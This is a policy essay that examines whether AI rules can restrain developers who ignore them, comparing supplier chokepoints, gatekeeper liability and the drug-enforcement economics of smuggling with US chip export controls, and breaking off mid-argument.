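# Do Rules Bind People Who Ignore Them? Supply Chain Chokepoints and AI

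## What the claim says and what a chokepoint is

The futility claim is the objection that a rule restrains only the people willing to obey it. It is a common argument against regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a government requires a licence or a safety test before anyone trains a very powerful AI system. According to the objection, conscientious companies will comply, but a criminal group, a hostile state or a firm that never reads the rules will carry on. The law would therefore slow the least worrying developers.

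One reply is that all developers, honest or not, need things they cannot make themselves. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can produce. A government that cannot make a buyer obey may still be able to stop the seller from selling. Governments have tried this with money laundering, illegal drugs and nuclear weapons, with mixed results, and the United States has tried it with AI chips since 2022.

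### An old argument about guns

The claim is much older than AI, and its best-known version comes from the American debate over gun control. In a newspaper column, *The 'Gun Control' Farce*, the economist Thomas Sowell (2015) called it "a mystery" that anyone would expect criminals who ignore the law against murder to respect a law about guns. He also argued that a law passed today does nothing about the many millions of guns Americans already own, which can last for centuries.

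Cook and Leitzel (1996), in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*, restated the gun argument as a syllogism: regulations apply only to the formal market, meaning licensed dealers; criminals get their guns through informal channels; therefore regulations cannot affect the supply of guns to criminals. They object that the conclusion does not follow, because a rule on the formal market can still change what is for sale in the informal one. They also doubt the first premise, since police can go after informal sellers directly.

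Sowell's version is about what a criminal is willing to do, and he is surely right that someone prepared to commit murder will not be deterred by a form. The syllogism is about where the goods come from, which is a factual question with different answers for different goods.

Cook and Leitzel took their title from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) catalogued three stock arguments against reform. Hirschman (1988) had already sketched them in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will produce the opposite of what reformers want, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier achievement. The futility thesis holds that the reform will change only the surface of society and leave its "deep" structures as they were. Hirschman summed up this third thesis with the French maxim that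 the more things change, the more they stay the same.

Hirschman thought it difficult to argue both that a reform will backfire and that it will do nothing, and he observed that different critics usually make the two arguments. In the gun version of the claim, Sowell makes both. He holds that gun laws have no effect on criminals and that a disarmed population makes crime safer for them. Both can be true because the law disarms householders but not criminals. The AI version has the same structure, with careful laboratories in place of disarmed householders.

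None of this shows that the claim is wrong. Hirschman added in a footnote that "reactionaries" are not the only people who make these arguments, and that groups out of power generally use them against whatever the people in power are doing. An argument can be a cliché and still be correct about a particular law. To find out whether it is correct, one has to settle what it would mean for a law to have no effect.

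### Three meanings of "bind"

When people say that a rule binds somebody, they may have any of three things in mind.

- Obedience: the actor changes course because the rule exists, out of respect for it or fear of the penalty. A company that cancels an order after its lawyer reads the regulation is an example.
- Prevention: the actor wants to go ahead, tries, and fails, because nobody will sell it the goods or nobody will sell it enough of them.
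- Cost: the actor gets the goods but pays more, waits longer, settles for something worse or runs a higher risk of arrest.

Sowell's remark about murderers is evidence only that such people won't obey a rule. The futility claim is much stronger. It is true of a given rule only if the rule also neither prevents the act nor raises its cost, and the actor's bad character doesn't establish that.

The difference between hindering a buyer and stopping one is also a matter of degree. A buyer with $10 million and one year gets half as many chips if a control doubles their price, and none in time if it extends the wait to eighteen months. A buyer with a billion dollars and a decade would hardly notice either change. So it makes little sense to ask whether a control binds without specifying the buyer.

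Gun surveys show that a single law can stop some people, delay others and have no effect on the rest. Vital City's *The Case Against Futility*, a June 2025 essay in favour of gun regulation, describes surveys of people who cannot legally buy a gun because they are under age or have criminal records. Some would like a gun but do not know how to get one. Others say getting one would take them a week or more. The rest, mostly people with closer ties to criminal networks, report ready access. The essay uses the economists' term "transactions costs" for the effort, delay and risk involved in addition to the money price.

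Each meaning needs different evidence. A smuggling case proves that prevention failed at least once, but it doesn't show what the customer paid, how long the order took or how many other customers gave up. Those who gave up are hard to count because they leave no court records.

### Who ignores the rules

A non-compliant actor here is any person, group, firm or state that will not obey a rule merely because it is the rule. These actors vary widely, and the table roughly describes five of them.

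| Actor | Money | Patience | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | Varies, but it watches its costs | Short: it has a product to launch | Ordinary supply, with invoices and technical support |
| Criminal group | Whatever the trade earns | Short: it wants a steady income | Regular supply at a price that leaves a profit |
| Terrorist group | Usually little | Sometimes long, though every month risks discovery | Enough for one success |
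| Company barred from buying | Very large | Limited by its competitors' pace | Large quantities of recent models, year after year |
| State | Largest of all | Decades if necessary | Secure supply, preferably its own |

The careless firm is the easiest case because it has no plan to evade anything, so an awkward question from a supplier may be enough to change its behavior. A criminal group will accept a higher price as long as its customers cover it. If they stop, the group can turn to substitution, which means switching to another input, supplier or method.

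Terrorist groups are harder to classify. They have little money, so higher costs stop them sooner than they stop the others. But one success may be all they want, so a control that stops nine attempts in ten still leaves a serious problem.

A barred company can outbid almost anyone for chips, but it is vulnerable because it needs tens of thousands of them, in buildings with large power supplies. It also needs the next generation of chips when its rivals have it. Of these actors, only a state can build a replacement industry, so controls can usually do no more than delay a state.

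These categories overlap, because a terrorist group with a government sponsor has some of that government's money, and a barred company may have its own government's backing.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly distinguishes three groups that might tamper with controls built into chips: commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Ansari argues that the controls should make evasion cost more than compliance for the first two groups. For states, the aim is only that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. A state laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but doing that to thousands, one at a time, would be economically implausible.

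### Controls on suppliers

An upstream control puts the legal duty on whoever makes or sells an input, rather than on its final user. For example, the law requires shopkeepers who sell beer to ask young customers for proof of age. The control relies on the shopkeeper, who could lose their licence, so it does not need a sixteen-year-old who wants beer to be willing to obey the law.

A sixteen-year-old can still get around the minimum drinking age by borrowing an identity card or asking an older friend to buy alcohol, and many do. But Vital City cites the well-documented effect of minimum drinking ages on traffic deaths and violent crime, so the extra trouble evidently deters enough teenagers to reduce traffic deaths.

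This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of supply controls. The shopkeeper is a gatekeeper, a private party that the law requires to refuse or report suspect customers. Asking for proof of age is a very simple know-your-customer check; a bank or chip seller must also find out who owns the customer and what the customer wants the product for. Diversion is the movement of a legally sold good to a buyer or use that the law forbids, as when the older friend hands over the beer. In the chip trade, the diverter is often a front company, a firm that exists to hide the real buyer.

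A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that has few suppliers and that most users of an input must go through. If there are only five sellers, an inspector can visit all of them, and a buyer they all refuse has nowhere else to go. Beer, by contrast, is hard to control strictly because many shops sell it and any adult can buy it. For control to work, the government must also have legal power over the sellers, or influence with a government that does, and the buyer must have no adequate substitute.

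### The AI supply chain

The input here is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It passes through several parties before it reaches developers.

The supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is their only commercial supplier, which makes this chokepoint as narrow as possible. Ansari lists export restrictions on these machines among the controls already in force.

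Most chip companies design their products and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the next two firms at 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, after a quarter in which SMIC's revenue rose by 20%.

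These shares cover all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, so they understate the concentration that matters for AI. Ansari counts only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge as of 2023. But SMIC, the world's third-largest foundry overall, is Chinese, so it is unlikely to help enforce American rules.

Nvidia is the dominant designer of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of all AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's accounting for much of the rest. Buyers on the open market have less choice than this suggests, because Google and Amazon have kept most of their chips for their own data centres. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's position.

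The same paper bears on Sowell's point about stock. A gun from 1950 still fires as well as it ever did, while Nvidia's data centre chips have doubled in speed about every 1.43 years on 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI work. At that rate, a new chip is roughly eleven times as fast as a five-year-old one. Old chips still work, but a developer who can't replace them falls behind one who can.

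The supply chain widens after the chip designers. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro install the chips in complete machines, and resellers sell those machines to customers around the world. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, but a reseller needs only an office and some credit, so reselling is a natural place for a front company to enter the chain.

The chain then narrows again, because a handful of companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google as the largest owner. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that Nvidia's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue.

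The last stage is the cloud customer, who rents time on chips in someone else's data center. Large customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, out of a total of roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of compute that one Nvidia H100 chip would supply.) The rest went to a much larger number of users, and anyone with a network connection and a means of payment can join them from anywhere without a chip crossing a border.

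### US chip rules since 2022

The American controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that decides which exports need a licence. The governance researcher Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, called the early rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. The rules have developed unevenly since then.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
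- October 2023: BIS tightens the performance limits, which catches the slower models that Nvidia had designed for China to fit under the earlier ones.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for AI chips covering the whole world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.
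- April 2025: the US government stops sales to China of the H20, another Nvidia chip made for that market. About four months later it lets them resume in return for a 15% fee, and the Chinese government then discourages its own companies from buying.
- 13 January 2026: BIS begins to consider licences for the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the conditions: a cap on shipments to China at half of those to US users, a detour through an American laboratory that triggers a 25% tariff, and know-your-customer checks. They cite an estimate that the cap would admit just under a million H200s. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.
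- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that a sale to any company with an ultimate parent in China needs a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: a new rule takes effect on remote access, which Chinese companies had used to reach chips they could not buy, as McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

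The remote-access part of the November rule applies when a seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is around 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

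A Chinese company that wanted H20s in April 2025 had to wait about four months for the US government to reverse its policy, and within nine months it could apply for a far better chip. For a company that had planned to rent chips in Malaysia, the rules have tightened instead. A patient buyer may gain as much from waiting for the rules to change as from any way around the current ones.

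## The argument that only the law-abiding are restrained

One of the fullest cases for the futility claim about AI comes from Steven Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy who now works at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) objects to rules on development, meaning the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of models. He accepts rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which he considers workable. Some governments already have such rules.

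### Koonin's three constraints

The first constraint is verification, which Koonin explains by comparison with nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit enrichment plants and inventory uranium. He thinks they would find almost nothing to inspect in AI. A data centre that trains a language model differs from one that forecasts the weather "only in degree, not in kind". Model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, take seconds to copy, and researchers have published the main methods. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build AI. Biological weapons fall between the two, because companies that make DNA to order can check their orders for dangerous sequences.

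The second is self-interest. Koonin holds that countries keep international promises when that requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires a lot. His main example is climate policy, where governments negotiated at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris and then fell far short of their ambitions. Governments would be more tempted to break promises about AI, because it offers military advantages as well as economic ones. He adds that signatories have repeatedly violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a think-tank essay against a moratorium, cites the Soviet Union, which raced ahead with biological weapons despite a treaty against them.

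The third constraint is that AI is useful. For most countries, nuclear restraint meant giving up only a bomb, while restraint on AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug development. Koonin doubts that any administration could long resist the doctors, farmers and software developers who want these things. This is a prediction that the law-abiding will tire of their own rules. It applies less to chip export controls, because when a Chinese company cannot buy a chip, the American chipmaker loses but an American oncologist does not.

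Koonin's main conclusion, which he draws from the first two constraints, is that an international regime would restrain the rivals of the most worrying states but not those states themselves. He argues that democracies would comply, and that everyone could see them complying, while authoritarian states could comply or not as they pleased.

The verification constraint is open to dispute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, outlines what it presents as workable ways to check compliance with AI agreements. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run checks without exposing each other's secrets. But somebody still has to build all this, and a state that intends to cheat can refuse to let the hardware in, so Koonin's point about self-interest holds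 even if the engineering works.

### Pauses and open models

Similar reasoning appeared early in the debate over pausing AI. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. By September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson was saying that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

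PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, concedes in *Mitigating pause failures* that a ban could drive development underground, and that a rogue actor might then be the first to reach superintelligence. It proposes tracking sales of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and using sanctions or, in extreme cases, military force to punish countries that break the treaty. PauseAI and Belrose agree that some people would ignore a ban, but they disagree in part about whether anyone could find those people through what they buy.

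A related worry is about open models, whose weights anyone can download. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposes most rules on model development. In the notes to its January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm warns that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open releases and pushes builders towards Chinese open models. On this account, American developers obey the rules or hold back in anticipation of them, and their users switch to a supplier outside American law.

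Yet the firm does not regard every control as hopeless. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, an article on the firm's website, Casado (2024) lists attempts to "regulate math" and to put backdoors in cryptography among policies that have failed every time. But he says that export restrictions on chips have had "limited but likely positive outcomes" for the United States. He gives no figures, so this is weak evidence that the restrictions worked, but it shows that a strong opponent of development rules can treat hardware as a separate case. Unlike a mathematical method, which anyone can copy, a chip has to come from someone who has one.

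### The argument in premises

Without the examples, the argument runs like this:

1. A rule restrains a developer only if that developer decides to obey it.
2. Some developers will decide not to obey.
3. So the rule does not restrain those developers.
4. All of the most dangerous developers are among them.
5. So the rule restrains none of the most dangerous developers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion. The claim about the most dangerous developers is too strong, since a careless firm could do great harm and might well comply if reminded of the law. But a defender could drop the word "all" and still have a serious objection.

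The opening premise matters more. It is true of a voluntary pledge, a treaty with no inspections or penalties, and a law that requires developers to test their own models without anyone checking that they do. These rules work only if the user obeys them, so the futility claim holds for them.

For an upstream control the opening premise is false. Suppose a criminal group wants ten thousand AI chips and every seller refuses. The group has obeyed nothing, and it has no chips. To get back to the conclusion, the argument needs another premise, which one could call the availability premise: *a developer who ignores the rule can still get enough of the input, in time and at a price it can pay, without the knowing help of a supplier who obeys the rule.*

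The word "knowing" accounts for front companies, which buy from law-abiding suppliers by deceiving them. The premise could also be true because a supplier beyond the law's reach sells the same thing, enough of it is already in circulation, or the developer can make its own. Anyone who argues that an upstream control is futile has to show that at least one of these routes is open to the buyer in question.

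Koonin asserts something close to the availability premise. He says that controls on materials and facilities work when there are physical chokepoints and the technology is hard for others to replicate, and that AI has neither property. Part of his support is that compute is "commercially available". This is an odd reason, because a government may be able to order a commercial seller to stop selling, and a cloud provider can close an account. His claim that a provider could not tell the training of a 70-billion-parameter model from a weather forecast is stronger, because a supplier cannot refuse forbidden work that it cannot recognise. But a model of that size is small compared with the frontier systems he is writing about, and the largest training runs need far more hardware in one place.

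Koonin doesn't object in principle to working through suppliers. He recommends an international agreement that would make DNA companies screen their orders, because there the chokepoint is "real enough to give the agreement some teeth". The agreement can stop a terrorist who orders a dangerous sequence even if he doesn't respect it. So Koonin's disagreement with supporters of chip controls is mostly a factual one about whether compute is more like made-to-order DNA or published mathematics.

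Koonin's conclusion about international regimes also depends on how governments design them. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose that an international body certify whole countries. Members could refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and to export inputs such as specialised hardware to them. The scheme would then affect a state that had not agreed to it, provided that the state could not get the hardware elsewhere. Koonin could answer that members would have to keep turning down profitable sales, so his point about self-interest applies to them too. The American reversals on the H20 and H200 suggest that this objection has merit.

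### Unaffected, or better off?

Koonin calls some approaches to governing AI "not merely futile but counterproductive". This combines a weak claim, that a rule has no effect on actors who don't comply with it, and a stronger one, that the rule helps those actors by slowing their rivals.

Let *c* be the number of months by which a rule delays developers who comply, and *r* the number of months by which it delays a rival who does not. The weak version of the argument is that *r* = 0, and the strong version is that *c* is greater than *r*, so the rival gains *c* − *r* months on compliant developers.

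In an invented example, the complying developers are 12 months ahead of a rival, and a set of safety rules delays them by 6 months. If the rival carries on as before, the lead shrinks to 6 months. If the government also adds a chip control that delays the rival by 4 months, the weak version is false of the package as a whole, because the rival has lost time, but the lead still shrinks to 10 months. If the chip control delays the rival by 8 months, the lead grows to 14 months and the strong version is false too.

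So refuting the weak version doesn't refute the strong one. Koonin objects to regulation that slows Western development "without equivalently slowing others", which allows for a rival that is also slowed but still comes out ahead.

The two versions also need different evidence. Testing the weak version requires comparing what non-compliant actors obtained, when and at what price, with what they would have obtained without the rule. A few smuggling cases are not enough for that comparison. The strong version also requires an estimate of how much the rule delayed those who obeyed it. Koonin does not estimate the delay for either group. He argues from how states have behaved under earlier agreements, which is a reason to expect cheating but is little help in estimating how many months the cheating would save.

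It also matters whether a shorter lead would do harm. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination. Without answers to these questions, it is unclear whether losing two months would be catastrophic or barely noticeable.

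A rival's speed also depends partly on everyone else's. If developers around the world work from published methods, as Koonin says, a slowdown among those who publish gives the others less to copy. That would make *r* larger than zero even without a chip control, though nobody in this debate offers a figure for it. A rival may also rely on the leader's hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises a policy paper in which Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories, its competitors, are close to the frontier partly because of smuggled chips and American compute in foreign data centres.

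Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the strong version and still wants to slow down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may hand it to authoritarian powers, and he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes that companies in democracies slow their progress while the United States seeks safety coordination with China and keeps its export controls. In the terms above, the slowdown raises *c*, and he is counting on the export controls to keep *r* high enough to preserve the lead.

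Others would go further than Amodei, and their plans also have to deal with the strong version of the argument. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making AI very safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI development at once and try hard for an international deal. If China proved determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

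The strong version doesn't require anyone to break a law. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, applies it to a voluntary pause. He argues that companies need a lead to afford expensive safety measures, so if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company can make its pause conditional and resume training if the others do not follow. The company would then lose roughly as much time as the trial lasted, and its staff could work on safety and products in the meantime. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

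### Laws against theft and murder

One reply to the futility claim is that people also break the laws against theft and murder, yet few people want to repeal them. Such laws deter some people who would otherwise offend. They also incapacitate offenders, since a burglar in prison cannot burgle houses, whatever he thinks of the law. So even a rule that applies directly to the user can restrain someone who has decided to ignore it, as long as the police can catch him.

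Opponents of development rules also rely on laws that some people ignore. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* argues that regulating development is an indirect approach, while regulating harm "aims straight at the target". To prevent fraud, the firm would prosecute fraudsters instead of asking everyone who builds a tool to assess how fraudsters might misuse it. But fraudsters ignore the law against fraud too, so if that made a law useless, the firm's own proposal would also be useless. Its better argument is that the cost of audits and impact assessments burdens start-ups more than large companies. Even so, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for a national standard of transparency for AI models.

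The comparison with theft and murder is a good answer when the concern is a careless firm or a criminal group at home, but a poor one when it is a rival state, because nobody can arrest a state. Koonin makes a similar point about proposals to supervise AI laboratories the way examiners supervise banks. A bank has to accept supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI laboratory could move abroad, and no domestic supervisor has jurisdiction over the developers already there. Other governments can threaten a state with sanctions or force, but to act on the threat they have to detect the violation and accept the harm to themselves from punishing it. The threat also has to outweigh what the state expects to gain, which could be a great deal if it believes that AI will decide wars.

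Laws against murder and rules on AI also differ in what counts as success. A murder law succeeds if it makes murder rarer, even if some murders still happen. Only a few states could build the most powerful AI systems, but if the fear is that one of them will build something catastrophic, a deterrent succeeds only if it works on all of them.

Refusing to sell a state what it needs doesn't depend on a court, the state's fear of punishment, or proof of wrongdoing. The United States, for example, restricted chip sales to China without first showing that any particular buyer had broken a rule. How much such a refusal hurts the state depends on whether it can find the chips elsewhere or make them, which is the availability premise.

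## The argument that supplier controls reach people who ignore the rules

Supporters of supplier controls deny the availability premise, but they disagree about how much of it is false. On the exclusion view, a buyer that sellers refuse to supply cannot get enough chips at all. On the cost-and-delay view, the buyer still gets chips, but later, in smaller numbers and at a higher price.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, put the exclusion view about as strongly as anyone. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of global controls on who makes chips, who receives them and who may use them in bulk. These controls would make dangerous AI development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". They admit that some parts of the plan, particularly limits built into the hardware, are not ready for use.

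The cost-and-delay view is a weaker claim and harder to refute, because it allows for smuggled chips that arrive a year late at double the price. A year's delay matters a lot to someone trying to preserve a lead over a rival, but much less to someone who thinks the first dangerous system will be a catastrophe whenever it arrives.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The standard legal theory of such controls comes from the law professor Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it. Accountants and lawyers, for example, can often disrupt a client's fraud by refusing to work on it. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes:

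- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter it. A foreign state that wants AI for its army fits this easily.
- Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in. A chip seller earns money on every sale, so this holds too.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A chip seller can do this only if the buyer has nowhere else to go.
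- The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Looking up a customer's headquarters is cheap, but finding out who really owns a month-old company in a third country may not be.

Sowell's murderer, whom no gun law will deter, is a reason to give up on regulation under the futility view, but a reason to look for a gatekeeper under Kraakman's scheme. A gatekeeper can stop him only if he can't get what he needs elsewhere, which is the reverse of the availability premise, and Kraakman's theory doesn't establish whether any particular market meets that condition.

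Kraakman also distinguished three jobs that a gatekeeper can do. A whistleblower reports suspicious conduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to watch and influence what it does over time. A reseller that ships one order of servers can do little more than act as a bouncer. A cloud provider deals with the same customer every month, so it could in principle do more.

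Even a well-placed gatekeeper may not want to police its customers. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists the familiar problems: gatekeepers are paid by their clients, they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and when several work on one transaction, their checks can leave gaps. The chip trade has the same weaknesses. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder to a reseller, and each can assume that another has checked the final customer.

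The law can accidentally make this worse. Zittrain recounts two American cases about defamatory posts on early online services. CompuServe escaped liability in 1991 because the court saw it as a passive distributor. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it had tried to screen what its users wrote. Congress later overrode the Prodigy ruling, but a rule that makes sellers liable only for what they know can easily recreate the incentive not to look. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on what the seller knows, so it matters a lot how the government treats sellers that deliberately avoid finding out.

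The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels propose a remedy borrowed from money laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report mere suspicions to a regulator and would get immunity in return. Tuch supports the idea but has a reservation about the immunity. Broad immunity would let a firm stop checking once it has filed its report, while narrow immunity would make the report one more expense, and possibly evidence that the firm had seen warning signs. He would also encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to share what they know, because each may know too little on its own to become suspicious.

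### Enforcement as a tax

A buyer turned away by every lawful seller can still try a smuggler. In their 1986 essay "Risks and Prices", the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman reasoned that drug dealers are in business to make money, so they pass on to their customers whatever enforcement costs them. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) restate and revise the theory in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, where they write that enforcement "acts almost like a tax".

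Suppose the police seize a third of all drugs every year. Dealers respond by shipping 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram their customers use, and the price rises to cover the half-kilogram they expect to lose. In general, if the police seize a fraction *s*, dealers have to ship 1/(1 − *s*) units for each unit they deliver. Dealers also want extra pay for the risk of prison or violence, as deep-sea divers do for dangerous work.

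This tax can be enormous. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that in 1990 the wholesale price in Colombia made up about 1% of cocaine's street price in the United States, while compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% and for physical danger 33%. A courier firm would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but the same journey added around $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

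But raising the tax further seems to achieve little. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller in 2005 ran more than five times the risk of prison that a seller ran in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. They still think the theory holds on average in the long run. They add that modest enforcement may bring most of the benefit, and that governments can more easily stop a mass market from forming than shrink an existing one. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, similarly find that prohibition itself keeps prices far above legal levels, but they find little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. If the chip market behaves like the cocaine market, having a control at all matters more than doubling the number of inspectors.

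Smuggled chips may not behave like cocaine, because nearly all of cocaine's price is the tax imposed by prohibition, whereas a data centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars before it is smuggled. How much smuggling adds to that depends on whether smugglers' costs are fixed per unit or rise with the value of the goods. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. If better policing raises the border price to $75,000, dealers might add only the extra $25,000, which raises the street price by about 5%. Or their other costs, such as theft by employees, might grow with the value of the goods, in which case the street price rises by the full 50%. The evidence on drugs doesn't settle which is right. For chips, a fixed cost per smuggled unit would be a small tax, and actual mark-ups would show whether the tax is larger.

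A tax also restrains only buyers who are put off by the higher price. When demand hardly responds to price, restricting supply increases sellers' total revenue. A rich company desperate to keep up with its rivals would buy almost as much at the higher price, which would make smuggling more profitable.

On supply, the comparison with drugs favours chip controls. When a government destroys drug crops in one country, farmers elsewhere plant more. Smugglers cannot make Nvidia chips, so they have to divert them from the lawful supply chain, and to get more they have to deceive more gatekeepers. This limits the illegal trade, though the limit could be high.

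### Does AI have a physical chokepoint?

If Koonin is right that AI has no physical chokepoint, there is no such ceiling. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest opposing case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its nineteen contributors, several of them from OpenAI, differ on which policies would be desirable, but the paper argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

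Compute is *detectable* because large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is *excludable* because chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can keep it from others. It is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and calculate what they can do. Its *supply is concentrated* because a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of EUV machines. Data, algorithms and trained models lack most of these properties because they are information, which can be copied without removing the original.

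Koonin's assertion is therefore wrong about buyers who want to train a frontier model from scratch. A credit card and a cloud account are enough to get started, but an unknown buyer can't use them to get tens of thousands of chips without a company noticing the order. Three parts of the assertion are still correct.

Supplier controls are weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, because running the model takes far less hardware than training it did and no supplier can withhold the weights. Zittrain describes something similar in music piracy. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, but the ruling had no practical effect on how people obtained and used such software, and newer file-sharing systems often had no central company to sue. Chip controls can delay the training of a dangerous open model, but they cannot recall the model after its weights are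 published.

Supplier controls also miss small systems. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models, such as specialised military AI, could be dangerous without using much compute. They list algorithmic progress as another limit, because it lets developers do more with the same chips.

Finally, Koonin claims that nobody can tell dangerous training from a weather forecast. Scher and Thiergart (2024) partly agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect that a well-resourced state could defeat attempts to classify a data centre's work from outside signs such as power consumption. They suggest making the forbidden work impractical instead. For example, inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but would not let the group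 take part efficiently in a larger training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, but also inspectors inside the building.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many small sites work as one large one. This makes training harder to detect, since there may be no giant building to find, but chip supply remains concentrated because the chips at all those sites still come from the same few factories.

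### One purchase or fifty

Supplier checks don't have to be very good to stop a buyer who has to make many purchases. If sellers catch each purchase by a disguised buyer with probability *p*, the buyer completes *n* purchases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

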